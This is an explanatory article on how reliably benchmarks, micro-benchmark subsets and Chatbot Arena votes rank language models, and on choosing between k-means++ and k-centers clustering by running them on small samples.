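*How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* (Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta, 2025; ICLR 2026) groups pairs of models by their gap on the full benchmark, in bands half a point wide, and measures how often the better model in each band also leads on the subset. The *minimum detectable ability difference* (MDAD) is the smallest gap at which this happens at least 80% of the time. A lower MDAD is better because it means the subset can distinguish closer models. The measure is based on statistical power analysis, which estimates how likely an experiment is to detect a real effect. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) had used power analysis to show that many experiments in language research were too small.

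The experiment covered four benchmarks: MMLU, MMLU-Pro, BIG-bench Hard (a collection of difficult reasoning tasks) and GPQA (448 graduate-level science questions). Yauney and colleagues used stored answers from 366 models for MMLU and from more than 400 for each of the others. In each of 50 trials, they split each benchmark's questions into two random halves and the models into 300 source and 50 target models. They chose subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions from one half, using four selection methods and two kinds of random sampling. In most of the results, "full benchmark" therefore means the half from which the subset came, about 6,000 questions for MMLU-Pro.

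With 10 questions, no method reliably ordered models 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro or 4 points apart on BIG-bench Hard. On BIG-bench Hard, the best method had an MDAD of 6 points, and the others needed a gap of almost 15 points. On MMLU, the MDAD was 20 points for random sampling and 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks. Part of the problem is that 10 unweighted right-or-wrong answers allow only 11 possible scores, and the measure counts a tie as a failure.

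Anchor Points did best at the smallest sizes. With 10 MMLU-Pro questions, its MDAD was 5 points, compared with 19 for random sampling, according to the poster for *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?* In the original experiments, reported in *Anchor Points* (Vivek, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2023), 1 to 30 chosen questions also ranked 87 model-prompt combinations better than random questions did. Yauney and colleagues suspect the method does well because it selects questions by how the source models' confidence in the right answer varies together, which is close to what the MDAD measures. It also scores a target model by its confidence in the right answer instead of by whether its answer is right, which probably helps by making ties rare.

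The advantage over random sampling shrinks as the subset grows. With 50 MMLU-Pro questions, the MDAD was 4.1 points for Anchor Points, 5.2 for tinyBenchmarks and 6.6 for random sampling. With 100 questions, the MDADs were 3.7, 3.7 and 4.4. By about 250 questions, random sampling was competitive with the other methods and every MDAD was 2 points or less. With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points was the worst method. Nearly half of its 1,000 clusters held a single question, while the 100 largest held half the benchmark, so 100 answers carried half the weight.

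The paired formula gives 350 questions for a 2-point gap when two models disagree on 20% of questions. For 250 to be enough, they can disagree on at most about 14%. That is plausible here, since many models on a public leaderboard are modified versions of the same few originals. On GPQA, random sampling caught up at 200 questions, but each half of GPQA has only 224, so 200 questions are nearly the whole half and any method would do well.

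The MDAD can disagree with the two usual measures, rank correlation (τ) and average error in the scores. With 10 questions, Anchor Points had a τ of 0.73 on BIG-bench Hard and 0.43 on GPQA, but its MDAD was 6 points on both. The models' scores run from 25% to 75% on BIG-bench Hard and only from 21% to 45% on GPQA, so GPQA has fewer easy pairs to raise the correlation. Average error can also mislead. With 100 MMLU-Pro questions, Anchor Points estimated scores less accurately than random sampling but had the lower MDAD. This can happen because a subset that overstates both models' scores by 5 points still ranks them correctly.

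Developers mostly compare models of similar size, whose scores tend to be close. Yauney and colleagues looked at 32 instruction-tuned 8-billion-parameter models, most of which scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro. With 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5 points, and 51% of the pairs differed by 5 points or less. A subset of that size is unlikely to rank those pairs reliably, although it will get many of them right by chance. With 1,000 questions, most methods had an MDAD of 2 points, and 21% of the pairs differed by 2 points or less.

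A small subset can often identify the strongest models and still put the rest in the wrong order, because scores are closer together in the middle of the ranking. The best of the 32 models was more than 5 points ahead of two-thirds of the others, while a model in the middle differed by that much from only a third of them.

### Predicting a fresh draw of questions

Yauney and colleagues used the held-out half of each benchmark to test whether a subset predicts the ranking on new questions of the same kind. A selection method that had adapted to the particular questions in the first half would do worse on the held-out half.

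For subsets chosen from a whole benchmark, the MDAD was nearly the same on the second half as on the first for MMLU, MMLU-Pro and BIG-bench Hard, so the methods had not overfitted. The difference was larger on GPQA, which is much smaller.

They also chose a separate subset within each subject of MMLU-Pro. The MDAD on new questions then rose by 1.1 to 1.2 points for every method except Anchor Points, for which it rose by 0.4. Random sampling also got worse, although it cannot overfit because it ignores the models' answers. The size of the subjects is a more likely explanation than overfitting. Each half of a subject has about 430 questions, so a subset of 100 contains nearly a quarter of the questions on which it predicts the ranking. This overlap makes the prediction more accurate, and that advantage disappears on new questions. Close models may also rank differently on the two halves by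 chance.

### Whether the full benchmark can separate the models

A complete run settles which model scored higher on the benchmark's own questions. If those questions are themselves a sample, as Miller holds, the paired formula applies to the full set too. At 20% disagreement, a significance test can detect gaps as small as about 1.1 points on the 12,032 questions of MMLU-Pro, but only gaps of about 6 points or more on the 448 questions of GPQA.

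Kotawala found that four of the nine pairs of adjacently ranked models in the top ten on the Open LLM Leaderboard's version of MMLU-Pro did not meet the standard even with all 12,032 questions. The closest pair was 0.08 points apart, and separating them would take about 2.7 million questions. Among 40 pairs of smaller models on four other benchmarks, none of the seven pairs within 2 points met the standard, and every pair more than 5 points apart did.

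A lead may also come from a few subjects, so a new exam with a different mix of subjects could give a quite different gap. The fourth and fifth models on MMLU-Pro were 6.6 points apart, and by the simple calculation 433 questions would separate them. But the gap varied so much between subjects that the number rose to 13,621 when Kotawala allowed for this. With this adjustment, six of the nine pairs failed.

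Small benchmarks can fail to separate close models even when the models rarely disagree. *PolyRoute* (2026) has 322 test items, and its five best systems disagree on an average of 3.6% of them. At a 1% significance level, the smallest detectable gap is 3.6 points, which is larger than the 2.8-point gap between first and fifth place.

Language models also give different answers to the same question on different runs, so part of the measured disagreement between two models is chance. Wang found that this noise is usually larger than the noise from the choice of questions. With one answer per problem on HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, a typical pair of models must differ by about 8 points for a paired test to reach significance. Averaging many answers per problem reduces this to between 2 and 4 points. For the same total number of answers, using new questions is at least as good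 as repeating old ones, because new questions reduce both kinds of noise. Repeating questions is mainly useful when the benchmark has no more of them.

Adding questions of the same kind helps little when the benchmark is too easy. *FrontierMat* (2026) reports that two Qwen models scored 94.8% and 94.9% on MaScQA, an older test of materials science. With so few errors, they could differ in correctness on at most about 10% of its questions. On the harder FrontierMat problems, their scores differed by 18.7 points.

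Extra tasks make rankings of models as agents only somewhat more reliable, because the rankings also depend on the scaffold. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, analysed 30,859 agent runs on 22 benchmarks. They defined reliability as the share of the variation between scores that reflects lasting differences, from 0 to 1. Rankings of fixed combinations of model and scaffold had a reliability of 0.94 or more. The reliability of model rankings across scaffolds ranged from 0.15 to 0.84, because some models do better with one scaffold than with another. Even an unlimited number of similar tasks would raise those figures by at most 0.10. For ranking models across varied kinds of agent work, spreading the same number of tasks over nine benchmarks instead of one raises the projected reliability from 0.44 to 0.75.

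## Chatbot Arena: a ranking that two votes can change

Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, ranks models by what people prefer, whereas benchmarks like MMLU-Pro score a model against known answers. A visitor types a prompt, two models reply, and the visitor votes for the better reply or declares a tie. In its first year the site collected over two million votes on more than 150 models. Each vote compares only two models, so the site needs a way to combine the votes into one ranking.

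### From votes to scores

The site uses the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method from 1952 for ranking competitors by the results of pairwise contests. It gives each model i a score θᵢ and assumes that its chance of beating model j depends only on the difference between their scores:

P(i beats j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Equal scores give a 50% chance of winning, a lead of 1 gives 73% and a lead of 2.2 gives 90%. The curve is the same as in item response theory, with an opponent in place of a question. The fit finds the scores that make the recorded votes most probable. Only differences between scores matter, so the fit sets one model's score to 0.

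Suppose voters have compared models A and B with a weaker model C 1,000 times each, but never with each other. A won 900 votes and B won 901. If C's score is 0, a model that wins a share p of its votes against C has a score of ln(p / (1 − p)). A scores ln(900/100) = 2.197, and B scores ln(901/99) = 2.208. B ranks first, with a predicted 50.3% chance of beating A.

Removing two of the votes in which A lost to C leaves A with 900 wins in 998 votes. Its score rises to ln(900/98) = 2.217, and it takes first place from B.

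### Two votes out of 57,477

Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found the same effect in real data. They analysed 57,477 votes released by the site and, as the site does, counted a tie as half a win for each side. GPT-4-1106-preview ranked first and GPT-4-0125-preview, a later release of the same OpenAI model, ranked second. Removing two votes, or 0.003% of the total, reversed their order.

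In both votes, GPT-4-0125-preview lost to a much weaker model. One voter asked how to write Python classes that other people can install and preferred Vicuna-13b's answer, which broke off partway through. The other asked for challenging C++ projects for a student's CV and preferred the list from StripedHyena-Nous-7B, the 45th-ranked model. Many ideas on that list had little to do with C++. Huang and colleagues showed both pairs of answers to GPT-5.1, a newer OpenAI model, which chose GPT-4-0125-preview's answer each time.

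Removing three votes also changed which models were in the top five, and removing one was enough to change the top ten or the top twenty. Changing the top three required removing 29 votes.

The treatment of ties also affected which model ranked first. The first version of the study left ties out, which put GPT-4-0125-preview on top. Removing nine of the remaining 39,716 votes then moved GPT-4-1106-preview ahead.

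### Why upsets pull hardest

A vote's pull on a score depends on how unexpected the result was. Let y be 1 if A won the vote and 0 if it lost, and let p be the chance of winning that the fitted scores give it. If A has met only C, in n votes, removing one vote changes A's score by approximately

−(y − p) / (n × p × (1 − p))

In the example, n is 1,000 and p is 0.9, so the denominator is 90. Removing a loss raises A's score by 0.9/90, or 0.010, while removing a win lowers it by 0.1/90, or 0.0011. A loss to C therefore affects A's score nine times as much as a win over C. B's lead is 0.011, so removing two of A's losses is enough to put A ahead, whereas it would take the removal of 11 of B's wins to do the same.

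The gap grows as the two models become more unevenly matched. A model that should beat its opponent 90% of the time needs nine wins to make up for one loss, and at 95% it needs 19. On the real leaderboard, each model has met many opponents, and a change in one score shifts the others. A matrix that accounts for this replaces the denominator, but y − p still measures how surprising a result is.

### Finding the votes without trying every subset

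Testing every pair of votes would mean refitting the ranking 1.65 billion times. There are more than 10¹⁹⁴ possible sets of 57 votes (0.1% of the data).

Huang and colleagues fit the ranking once and use a general form of the formula above to estimate how much removing each vote would change the gap between two models. They select the votes whose removal would do most to close the gap and add up the estimated effects. If the total is large enough to reverse the order, they remove those votes and fit the ranking again. The sum is approximate because it treats each removal separately, but the second fit is exact, so any reversal it produces is real. To test whether the models in the top five can change, they compare models inside it with models outside it, starting with the closest pairs. A check on about 50,000 votes takes under three minutes on a personal computer.

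The method can still miss a fragile ranking. Several votes may matter a great deal together even though none matters much alone, which statisticians call masking. Huang and colleagues' counts are therefore upper limits, and a smaller set of votes might also change the ranking.

The idea comes from econometrics. Broderick, Giordano and Meager (2020) developed the approximation in *An Automatic Finite-Sample Robustness Metric* to test whether published findings depend on a handful of data points. One trial they tested studied microcredit in Mexico, with about 16,500 households. On average, access to credit appeared to lower business profits by $4.55 every two weeks, with a standard error of $5.88, so the trial found no clear effect. Removing one particular household changed the estimate to a gain of $0.40. With 15 households removed, it was a statistically significant gain of $7.03, with a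 standard error of $2.55.

### Other arenas, and sport

Huang and colleagues ran the same check on several other sets of comparisons. They also removed a random 1% of each set 100 times and counted how often the leader stayed first.

| Ranking | Comparisons | Removals that change first place | Leader unchanged after random 1% removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 57,477 | 2 (0.003%) | 77 of 100 trials |
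| NBA basketball teams | 109,892 | 17 (0.02%) | 100 |
| Chatbot Arena, AI judge | 49,938 | 9 (0.02%) | 100 |
| Vision Arena (questions about images) | 29,845 | 28 (0.09%) | 100 |
| Webdev Arena (building web pages) | 10,501 | 18 (0.17%) | 100 |
| Search Arena (models with web search) | 24,469 | 61 (0.25%) | 100 |
| ATP tennis players | 278 | 6 (2.2%) | 100 |
| MT-Bench, human votes | 3,355 | 92 (2.7%) | 100 |

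MT-Bench uses carefully written multi-turn questions, and most of its voters were graduate students. Huang and colleagues think the better questions and more skilled voters probably explain why its ranking is harder to overturn. A wider gap between the top models would also explain it. In the analysis without ties, MT-Bench's leader won 63% of its direct contests with the runner-up, compared with 55% on Chatbot Arena.

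The basketball result favours the explanation based on gaps. Careless voters cannot be the cause there, because nobody votes on who won a game, yet 17 of almost 110,000 games decide which team ranks first. Huang and colleagues also found that the Chatbot Arena ranking became more stable when they removed close rivals from the data. Without one of the two leading GPT-4 models, changing first place took 38 votes instead of two. Without four of the top five models, it took 63.

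### Worst-case and random removal

The two votes are the worst case, because the method searched for them. A random 1% of the Chatbot Arena data, about 575 votes, would include both only once in 10,000 draws. Removing a random 1% still changed the leader in 23 of 100 trials, through the combined effect of many ordinary votes, and removing a random 0.1% changed it in 3 of 100.

These trials show roughly how small the lead was. Removing a random share f of the votes shifts the gap between two scores by a random amount with a standard deviation of √(f / (1 − f)) times the standard error of the gap. When 1% of the votes are removed, that is a tenth of a standard error. If such shifts reverse the order 23% of the time, the lead must be about 0.07 standard errors, while a conventional significance test requires a lead of 1.96. Even if the measured gap were the true one, a fresh set of 57,477 votes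 would put the same model first only about 53% of the time. Raising that to 80% would take more than 100 times as many votes.

Nobody running a leaderboard would delete exactly those two votes, and a sceptic could object that any close contest looks fragile if the tester can choose which votes to delete. This objection is strong against strict versions of the test. The conference slides for *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top LLM Rankings* cite a rule of thumb that a finding is questionable if removing less than 1% of the data changes it.

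That rule becomes harder to pass as data accumulates. The standard error is σ/√N for N data points with noise σ, so it shrinks as N grows. Broderick and colleagues showed that the largest change from removing a fixed share of the data does not shrink this way. If the effects of individual points follow a bell curve, removing the worst 1% moves the estimate by about 0.027σ at any N. With 57,477 points, that is more than 6 standard errors. A lead of 5 standard errors, which is very unlikely to be due to chance, could therefore fail the 1% rule.

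The objection is much weaker when two votes can change the result, since everyday accidents can change that many. Tamara Broderick, who worked on both studies, told MIT News in February 2026 that perhaps the voters "mis-clicked or weren't paying attention". Some people also rig votes. Huang and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which a few hundred rigged votes, out of 1.7 million, were enough to change the top of the ranking. In the three-model example, a rigger could put A first by adding two votes for C over B.

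### What confidence intervals already show

The confidence intervals already show that first and second place are too close to call, because a lead of 0.07 standard errors is far too small for the two models' 95% intervals to separate. LMArena has used intervals to defend itself against a different critique, arguing in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that entering the same model twice produces scores within a reasonable confidence interval.

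Huang and colleagues therefore repeated their check on a ranking built from intervals, in which one model ranks below another only if its whole interval is lower, so several models can share first place. Removing 29 votes (0.05%) changed which models shared first place on Chatbot Arena, as did removing 25 on Search Arena (0.10%) and 125 on Vision Arena (0.42%). On Webdev Arena, one model led alone, and removing 160 votes (1.5%) left it sharing first place. These changes matter less than a new leader would, because any cutoff has some model close to it, and a model that just misses a tie for first is nearly as good as one that just makes it.

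The removal check is more useful where the assumptions behind the intervals fail. An interval describes how much scores would vary if the votes were independent random draws from the population of interest, but on Arena people choose their own prompts and one person may cast many votes. The check makes no assumption about how the votes arose. It finds a number of votes whose removal is enough to change the result, which a reader can compare with the number that might be careless, dishonest or untypical. If 1 voter in 200 clicks the wrong button, a ranking that depends on two votes in 57,477 is not safe, but one that depends on 2.7% of them probably is.

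### How the site reports ranks now

Arena now shows a raw rank and a *rank spread* beside each score. The raw rank is the model's position by score, and the rank spread runs from the best to the worst position that the confidence intervals allow. The best position is 1 plus the number of models whose intervals lie entirely above this model's interval. The worst is 1 plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the lower end of this model's interval. Two models count as tied if their spreads overlap.

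*Arena-Rank*, LMArena's announcement of its open-source ranking code, includes a list of ten models. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads with 1,124 points on the site's rescaled score, and its interval starts at 1,118. The second model's interval ends at 1,114, so Gemini's rank spread is 1 to 1. OpenAI's o3 is fourth with 1,079.4 points and a version of ChatGPT-4o is fifth with 1,078.1, but each has a margin of more than 6 points. Among these ten models, o3 could be anywhere from second to ninth. The list gives good evidence that voters prefer Gemini 2.5 Pro, but almost none that they prefer o3 to ChatGPT-4o.

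A new model's position is especially uncertain. Arena's policies, set out in *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, require at least 1,000 votes before a model appears on the leaderboard, and models typically get more. Against evenly matched opponents, 1,000 votes leave a margin of error of about 3 percentage points on the model's win rate, which is too wide to rank it among models of similar strength.

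Collecting more votes narrows the intervals. In May 2026 the site also began counting votes from ordinary one-model chats, which it converts into contests between two models. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that these voters favoured the model on the left and models from the same company as the one they had been talking to. The site added a term to the Bradley–Terry fit for each bias.

The changelog's entries from late April to late October 2026 list no check for influential votes. Huang and colleagues recommend running one before publishing a ranking, and also asking voters how confident they are. The Bradley–Terry fit could then give less weight to low-confidence votes.

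## Choosing between k-means++ and k-centers on a sample

A clustering algorithm divides a whole dataset into k groups, and each point's group depends on all the other points. This leaves no separate contests to count, unlike on Arena, where each vote records a contest between two models. Different algorithms often divide the same data quite differently, and practitioners have little guidance on which to use. The theorist Shai Ben-David has written that they often choose "in a very ad hoc, if not completely random, manner".

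In *From Large to Small Datasets*, Chatziafratis, Karmarkar and Vitercik (2024) asked whether one can choose a clustering algorithm by running every candidate on a small random subsample and keeping the most accurate. This works only if the same algorithm would also be the most accurate on the full dataset. The published version, *Accelerating data-driven algorithm selection for combinatorial partitioning problems*, was a spotlight paper at NeurIPS 2025, with Yingxi Li as an additional author. It keeps the clustering results and adds some for maximum cut, a problem about splitting networks in two.

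Accuracy measures agreement with the *ground truth*, the correct grouping, which takes a lot of work to determine. In medical pathology, for example, a specialist can label a few hundred tissue samples but not a whole archive. Cluster numbers are arbitrary, so the evaluator tries every way of pairing the algorithm's k clusters with the k true groups and keeps the pairing with the fewest misplaced points. Accuracy is the fraction of points placed correctly under that pairing. With two clusters it can't fall below 50%, because swapping the labels turns 40% into 60%.

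### Scoring a sample or running on a sample

The evaluator can safely use fewer labels by running every candidate on the full dataset, asking the specialist to label a random sample of points, and checking each algorithm's clusters against those labels. The clusters are fixed before the sample is drawn, so the misplaced share is an average over points and Hoeffding's inequality applies. The bound must hold at once for all k! ways of pairing clusters with the specialist's categories. For a margin of 5 percentage points at 95% confidence, 880 labels are enough for two clusters and 3,800 for ten, however large the dataset.

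The specialist only has to say whether two points belong to the same group, not name the group. Placing a point takes at most k such answers, one for each group.

This approach saves labels but not computing time, because every algorithm still has to process all the data. Chatziafratis and colleagues instead subsample first and run the algorithms only on the subsample. Hoeffding's inequality no longer applies to the result, since an algorithm may form different clusters when most of the points are missing.

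Computer scientists already had a way to shrink a clustering problem using a *coreset*, a small subset on which a chosen objective, such as the sum of squared distances to the nearest centre, is nearly the same as on the full data for every possible set of k centres. Centres that minimise the objective on the coreset therefore come close to minimising it on the full data. This doesn't help an evaluator who cares about the ground truth, because the correct grouping may not minimise any known objective.

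Suppose the true groups are two parallel rows of points, each 10 units long, with 2 units between them. Putting one centre in each row gives a mean squared distance of 10²/12, or 8.3. Splitting the points into a left half and a right half gives 5²/12 + 1², or 3.1. The left-right split is much better by the k-means objective, but its accuracy is 50%, the lowest possible. A coreset would preserve both mean squared distances almost exactly and lead to the same wrong grouping.

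### Learning from many small problems

A related theory covers samples of whole problems. In *data-driven algorithm selection*, a team collects many problem instances from its own application, runs each candidate algorithm on all of them, and keeps the one with the best average score. Each instance gives an algorithm one score, as a benchmark question does. About ln(40K)/(2e²) random instances are therefore enough to estimate the average scores of K algorithms to within e.

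Rishi Gupta and Tim Roughgarden developed the first framework of this kind based on learning theory. Balcan, Nagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *Learning-Theoretic Foundations of Algorithm Configuration for Combinatorial Partitioning Problems*, extended it to clustering and similar problems, where the candidates often form an infinite family. Balcan, Seiler and Sharma (2024), in *Accelerating data-driven algorithm design*, give an example of such a family that blends two rules for merging clusters. One rule merges the two clusters with the smallest distance between their closest members, and the other uses the distance between their farthest members. A weight between 0 and 1 sets the blend, and each value of the weight defines a different algorithm.

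With infinitely many candidates, ln(40K) is infinite, so the theory replaces it with the *pseudo-dimension*, which measures how many different patterns of high and low scores the family of candidates can produce on a set of instances. Balcan, Nagarajan and colleagues found that the pseudo-dimension has no constant upper bound, even for some families with one adjustable parameter.

These results limit how many instances a team needs, but the team must still run every candidate on every instance in full. People often test on smaller instances instead, usually without proof that the results carry over. *Comparative algorithm performance evaluation and prediction for the maximum clique problem* (2025) did this for finding the largest set of nodes in a network that all link to one another. It trained a model on small networks to predict which algorithm works best, and the model correctly predicted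 the best algorithms on much larger ones. All the runs on the small networks took 2,157 seconds, compared with 113,305 seconds for the large ones. The small networks were separate problems, not samples of the large ones.

Size generalization, by contrast, concerns a single large instance and a subsample drawn from it.

### One procedure for both algorithms

k-means++ and the k-centers heuristic of Teofilo Gonzalez both pick k data points as centres, one at a time, and then assign every point to its nearest centre. They differ only in how they pick the next centre, so Chatziafratis and colleagues write both as one procedure:

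1. Pick the first centre uniformly at random.
2. For every point x, compute d(x), the distance to the nearest centre so far.
3. Pick the next centre at random, with probability proportional to f(d(x)).
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until there are k centres.

For k-means++, f(d) = d², so a point's chance of becoming the next centre is proportional to the square of its distance from the nearest centre. For k-centers, f is 1 for the farthest point and 0 for every other point. If the first centre is at 0 on a line and the other points are at 1 and 10, k-means++ picks the point at 10 with probability 100/101, and k-centers always picks it.

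The expected sum of squared distances from k-means++ is provably within a factor of O(log k) of the lowest possible sum. With k-centers, the largest distance from any point to its centre is provably at most twice the smallest achievable. Neither guarantee concerns the ground truth, so a test is needed to find out which algorithm is more accurate on a given dataset.

Software packages usually run Lloyd's algorithm after k-means++, repeatedly moving each centre to the mean of its group. The analysis by Chatziafratis and colleagues covers only the choice of centres. Lloyd's algorithm can't increase the sum of squared distances, but it can raise or lower the accuracy.

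### Replacing each full pass with a short chain

Step 2 of the procedure needs a pass through all n points for each new centre, and step 3 needs the sum of f over all of them. Bachem, Lucic and colleagues (2016), in *Approximate K-Means++ in Sublinear Time*, avoided both for k-means++ with a Markov chain, a random process in which each state depends only on the one before. To pick the next centre:

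1. Draw a random point from the dataset and make it the current candidate.
2. Draw another random point. If its f is at least as large as the candidate's, it becomes the candidate. Otherwise it becomes the candidate with probability equal to its f divided by the candidate's.
3. Repeat step 2 until the chain has drawn m points. The last candidate becomes the centre.

If the candidate is 2 units from the nearest centre, a new point 3 units away always replaces it, and a point 1 unit away replaces it with probability 1/4. The rule uses only the ratio of two values of f, so the sum over all points cancels out. As m grows, the probability that a given point becomes the centre approaches its probability under the full procedure.

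Picking k centres this way, with a chain of m draws for each, takes about mk random points and at most mk² distance computations, whatever the size of the dataset. On the largest dataset that Bachem and colleagues used, 45.8 million records of web users, full k-means++ needs about 91 billion distance computations to pick 2,000 centres. A chain of 20 draws per centre needed 2,278 times fewer, and its sum of squared distances was 0.77% higher.

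Chatziafratis and colleagues extended the method from d² to any f, and required it to preserve the accuracy against any ground truth instead of the sum of squared distances.

### Zeta and the theorem

The length of the chain depends on how uneven the probabilities are. Chatziafratis and colleagues measure this with a parameter ζ (zeta):

ζ = max n × f(d(x)) / Σ f(d(y))

The sum runs over all n data points y. The maximum is over every point x and every set of up to k centres the algorithm might already have picked. ζ is therefore how many times more likely the most favoured point is to be picked than under a uniform draw. It is 1 if all points are always equally likely, and n if one point is certain to come next. The preprint gives this formula correctly, but the published version inverts each term of the sum instead of the whole sum.

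The theorem gives a chain length of order ζ × log(k/e). At that length, the sampled procedure's average accuracy is within e of the full procedure's, for any ground truth. Both averages are over the algorithm's random choices.

The first of the proof's three steps concerns a single choice of centre. Let p(y) be the probability that the full procedure picks point y, which is at most ζ/n by the definition of ζ. If the current candidate is x, the chain draws y with probability 1/n and accepts it with probability equal to the smaller of 1 and p(y)/p(x). The chance of moving to y is therefore at least p(y)/ζ, so each draw has at least a 1/ζ chance of acting as a fresh pick from p. The chance that this hasn't happened after m draws is at most (1 − 1/ζ)^m, which is less than exp(−m/ζ).

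Next, the proof adds up the errors over the k − 1 centres that come from chains. If each choice is off by at most e/(k − 1), the probabilities of whole sets of centres are off by at most e in total. Solving exp(−m/ζ) = e/(k − 1) gives a sufficient chain length:

m = ζ × ln((k − 1)/e)

In the last step, the misplaced share is always between 0 and 1, so a shift of e in the probabilities can change its average by at most e. The argument doesn't depend on which grouping is correct, so the result holds even if an adversary chooses the ground truth.

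Random points needed to bring the average accuracy within 5 points of the full procedure's:

| Clusters | ζ = 10 | ζ = 100 | ζ = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 30 | 300 | 3,000 |
| 10 | 470 | 4,700 | 47,000 |
| 100 | 7,500 | 75,000 | 750,000 |

The size of the dataset affects the required sample size only through ζ. With ten clusters and a ζ of 100, a sample of 4,700 points is enough for a million records or a billion.

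The evaluator also needs labels to estimate the sampled procedure's accuracy. As before, 880 labels give a 5-point margin for one run with two clusters. Each run picks different centres, so estimating the average accuracy also takes repeated runs. If the chain and the labels can each cause an error of 5 points, an estimate may be off by 10 points. By the 2e rule, the theorem then guarantees the right choice only if the two algorithms' accuracies differ by more than 20 points, though the errors will usually be smaller than these limits.

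### One distant point

A single outlier can make ζ so large that sampling saves nothing. Take 1,000 points and two clusters. The first centre is one of the points, 998 others are at distance 1 from it, and the last is at distance 100. For k-means++, the sum of squared distances is 998 + 10,000 = 10,998, so

ζ ≥ 1,000 × 10,000 / 10,998 ≈ 909

The chain then needs 909 × ln 20, or about 2,700 draws, more than the number of points in the dataset. Because the draws are with replacement, they would include about 93% of the points. If the outlier is at distance 3 instead, the ratio is 1,000 × 9 / 1,007, or about 9, and 27 draws are enough for this choice of centre.

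The sample has to be large, and a better proof would not change that. The full k-means++ procedure picks the point at distance 100 as its second centre 91% of the time. A random sample of 50 points contains that point only 5% of the time, so any method run only on the sample can pick it at most that often.

If the sample misses the outlier, the accuracy can change a great deal. Suppose the ordinary points form two true groups of equal size. If the outlier becomes a centre, it forms its own cluster and all the ordinary points fall into the other, so the accuracy is about 50%. Without the outlier, k-means++ may separate the two groups. If the true groups are instead the outlier and everything else, removing the outlier can lower the accuracy. In an example from Chatziafratis and colleagues, deleting a single outlier raises or lowers the accuracy by up to 50 points, depending on the ground truth.

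### How large zeta is on real data

Bachem and colleagues proved that ζ for k-means++ is at most four times the product of two ratios. The outlier ratio is the largest squared distance from the mean of the data divided by the average squared distance. The improvement ratio is the sum of squared distances with one centre divided by the lowest possible sum with k centres. They estimated both ratios for six datasets with 200 centres. The last two columns show how much higher the sum of squared distances was with a chain than with the full procedure, using 2,000 centres for the last three datasets.

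| Dataset | Points | Outlier ratio | Upper limit on ζ | Extra cost, 20 draws per centre | Extra cost, 200 draws per centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| USGS (earthquake records) | 59,209 | 2.7 | 550 | 2.6% | −0.8% |
| CSN (earthquake sensors) | 80,000 | 546 | 6,600 | 63.6% | 6.5% |
| KDD (proteins) | 145,751 | 1,268 | 9,200 | 32.6% | 1.0% |
| SONG (music) | 515,345 | 526 | 2,600 | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| BIGX | 11,620,300 | 7.8 | 440 | 0.1% | 0.0% |
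| WEB (web users) | 45,811,883 | 2.3 | 530 | 0.8% | 0.0% |

With 200 centres and an allowed error of 5 points, these limits require about 880,000 random points from WEB (1.9% of the data) and 730,000 from BIGX (6.3%). For the other four datasets, the required number of draws is larger than the dataset. The guarantee is therefore useful only for the two largest datasets, although the true ζ may be well below the limit.

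The chains did much better than the limits suggest, at least on the sum of squared distances. They converged most slowly on CSN and KDD, which have outlier ratios in the hundreds or more. SONG also has a high ratio, but picking centres at random there gives a sum only 10% higher than k-means++ does, so a poor chain does little harm. None of these experiments measured accuracy against a ground truth.

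Bachem and colleagues also tried the simplest shortcut, running ordinary k-means++ on a random subset. With the same number of distance computations as a chain of 200 draws, it produced 14.0% extra clustering error on CSN and 2.2% on KDD, about twice as much as the chain.

An evaluator can't easily check ζ in advance. *Fast and Provably Good Seedings for k-Means* points out that the outlier ratio alone takes two full passes through the data. Computing the improvement ratio exactly is NP-hard, so no known method does it efficiently for large datasets. The paper's estimates for the table came from running k-means++ itself, which the chain is supposed to avoid.

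Their solution is to make one full pass over the data after picking the first centre. Each draw is then uniform with probability one half, and otherwise picks a point with probability proportional to its squared distance from that centre. In the example with the outlier at distance 100, the chain draws the outlier 46% of the time instead of 0.1%, so about 6 draws are enough instead of 2,700. For 200 centres and an allowed error of 5% of the total variance, 1,550 draws per centre are enough for any dataset.

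This guarantee covers the sum of squared distances and doesn't carry over to accuracy. The proof shows that, for each new centre, either the chain closely matches the full procedure or the existing centres have already reduced the sum to a small fraction of its value with one centre. In the second case, the sum is low enough whichever point comes next, but the choice could still change the grouping and the accuracy.

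When ζ is unknown, Chatziafratis and colleagues suggest running the candidates on subsets of increasing size until the results settle. They tested this on maximum cut but not on clustering. It could fail on data like the example above, where results on small subsets would look settled until a subset included the outlier.

### Softmax k-centers

For the farthest-point rule, if no points tie for farthest, f is 1 for the farthest point and 0 for all the others, so ζ = n × 1/1 = n. The theorem then requires more draws than there are points. A 5% sample has a 5% chance of containing the farthest point.

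Chatziafratis and colleagues therefore analysed a smoother rule, *softmax k-centers*, with

f(d) = exp(βd/R)

R is the largest distance between any two points, and β sets how much the probability of choosing a point increases with its distance from the centres. At β = 0, all points are equally likely to be chosen. At β = 1, a point at the maximum distance is 2.7 times as likely to be chosen as a point right beside a centre, and at β = 5 it is 148 times as likely. As β grows, the rule approaches Gonzalez's.

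They proved that ζ is at most exp(2β) for any dataset, which is about 7 at β = 1 and about 22,000 at β = 5. For two clusters and an allowed error of 5 points, the chain needs about 22 draws at β = 1 and 66,000 at β = 5. The preprint didn't divide distances by R, so its bound was exp(2βR), and the same figures apply when βR is 1 or 5.

The factor of 2 is unnecessary in the published version because no distance is larger than R, so f lies between 1 and exp(β), and ζ can't exceed exp(β). This reduces the limits to 2.7 and 148, and the draws to about 8 and 445. The exponential growth is unavoidable. If all points but one are in the same place and the remaining point is at distance R from them, ζ is at least exp(β)/2 once the dataset is large enough.

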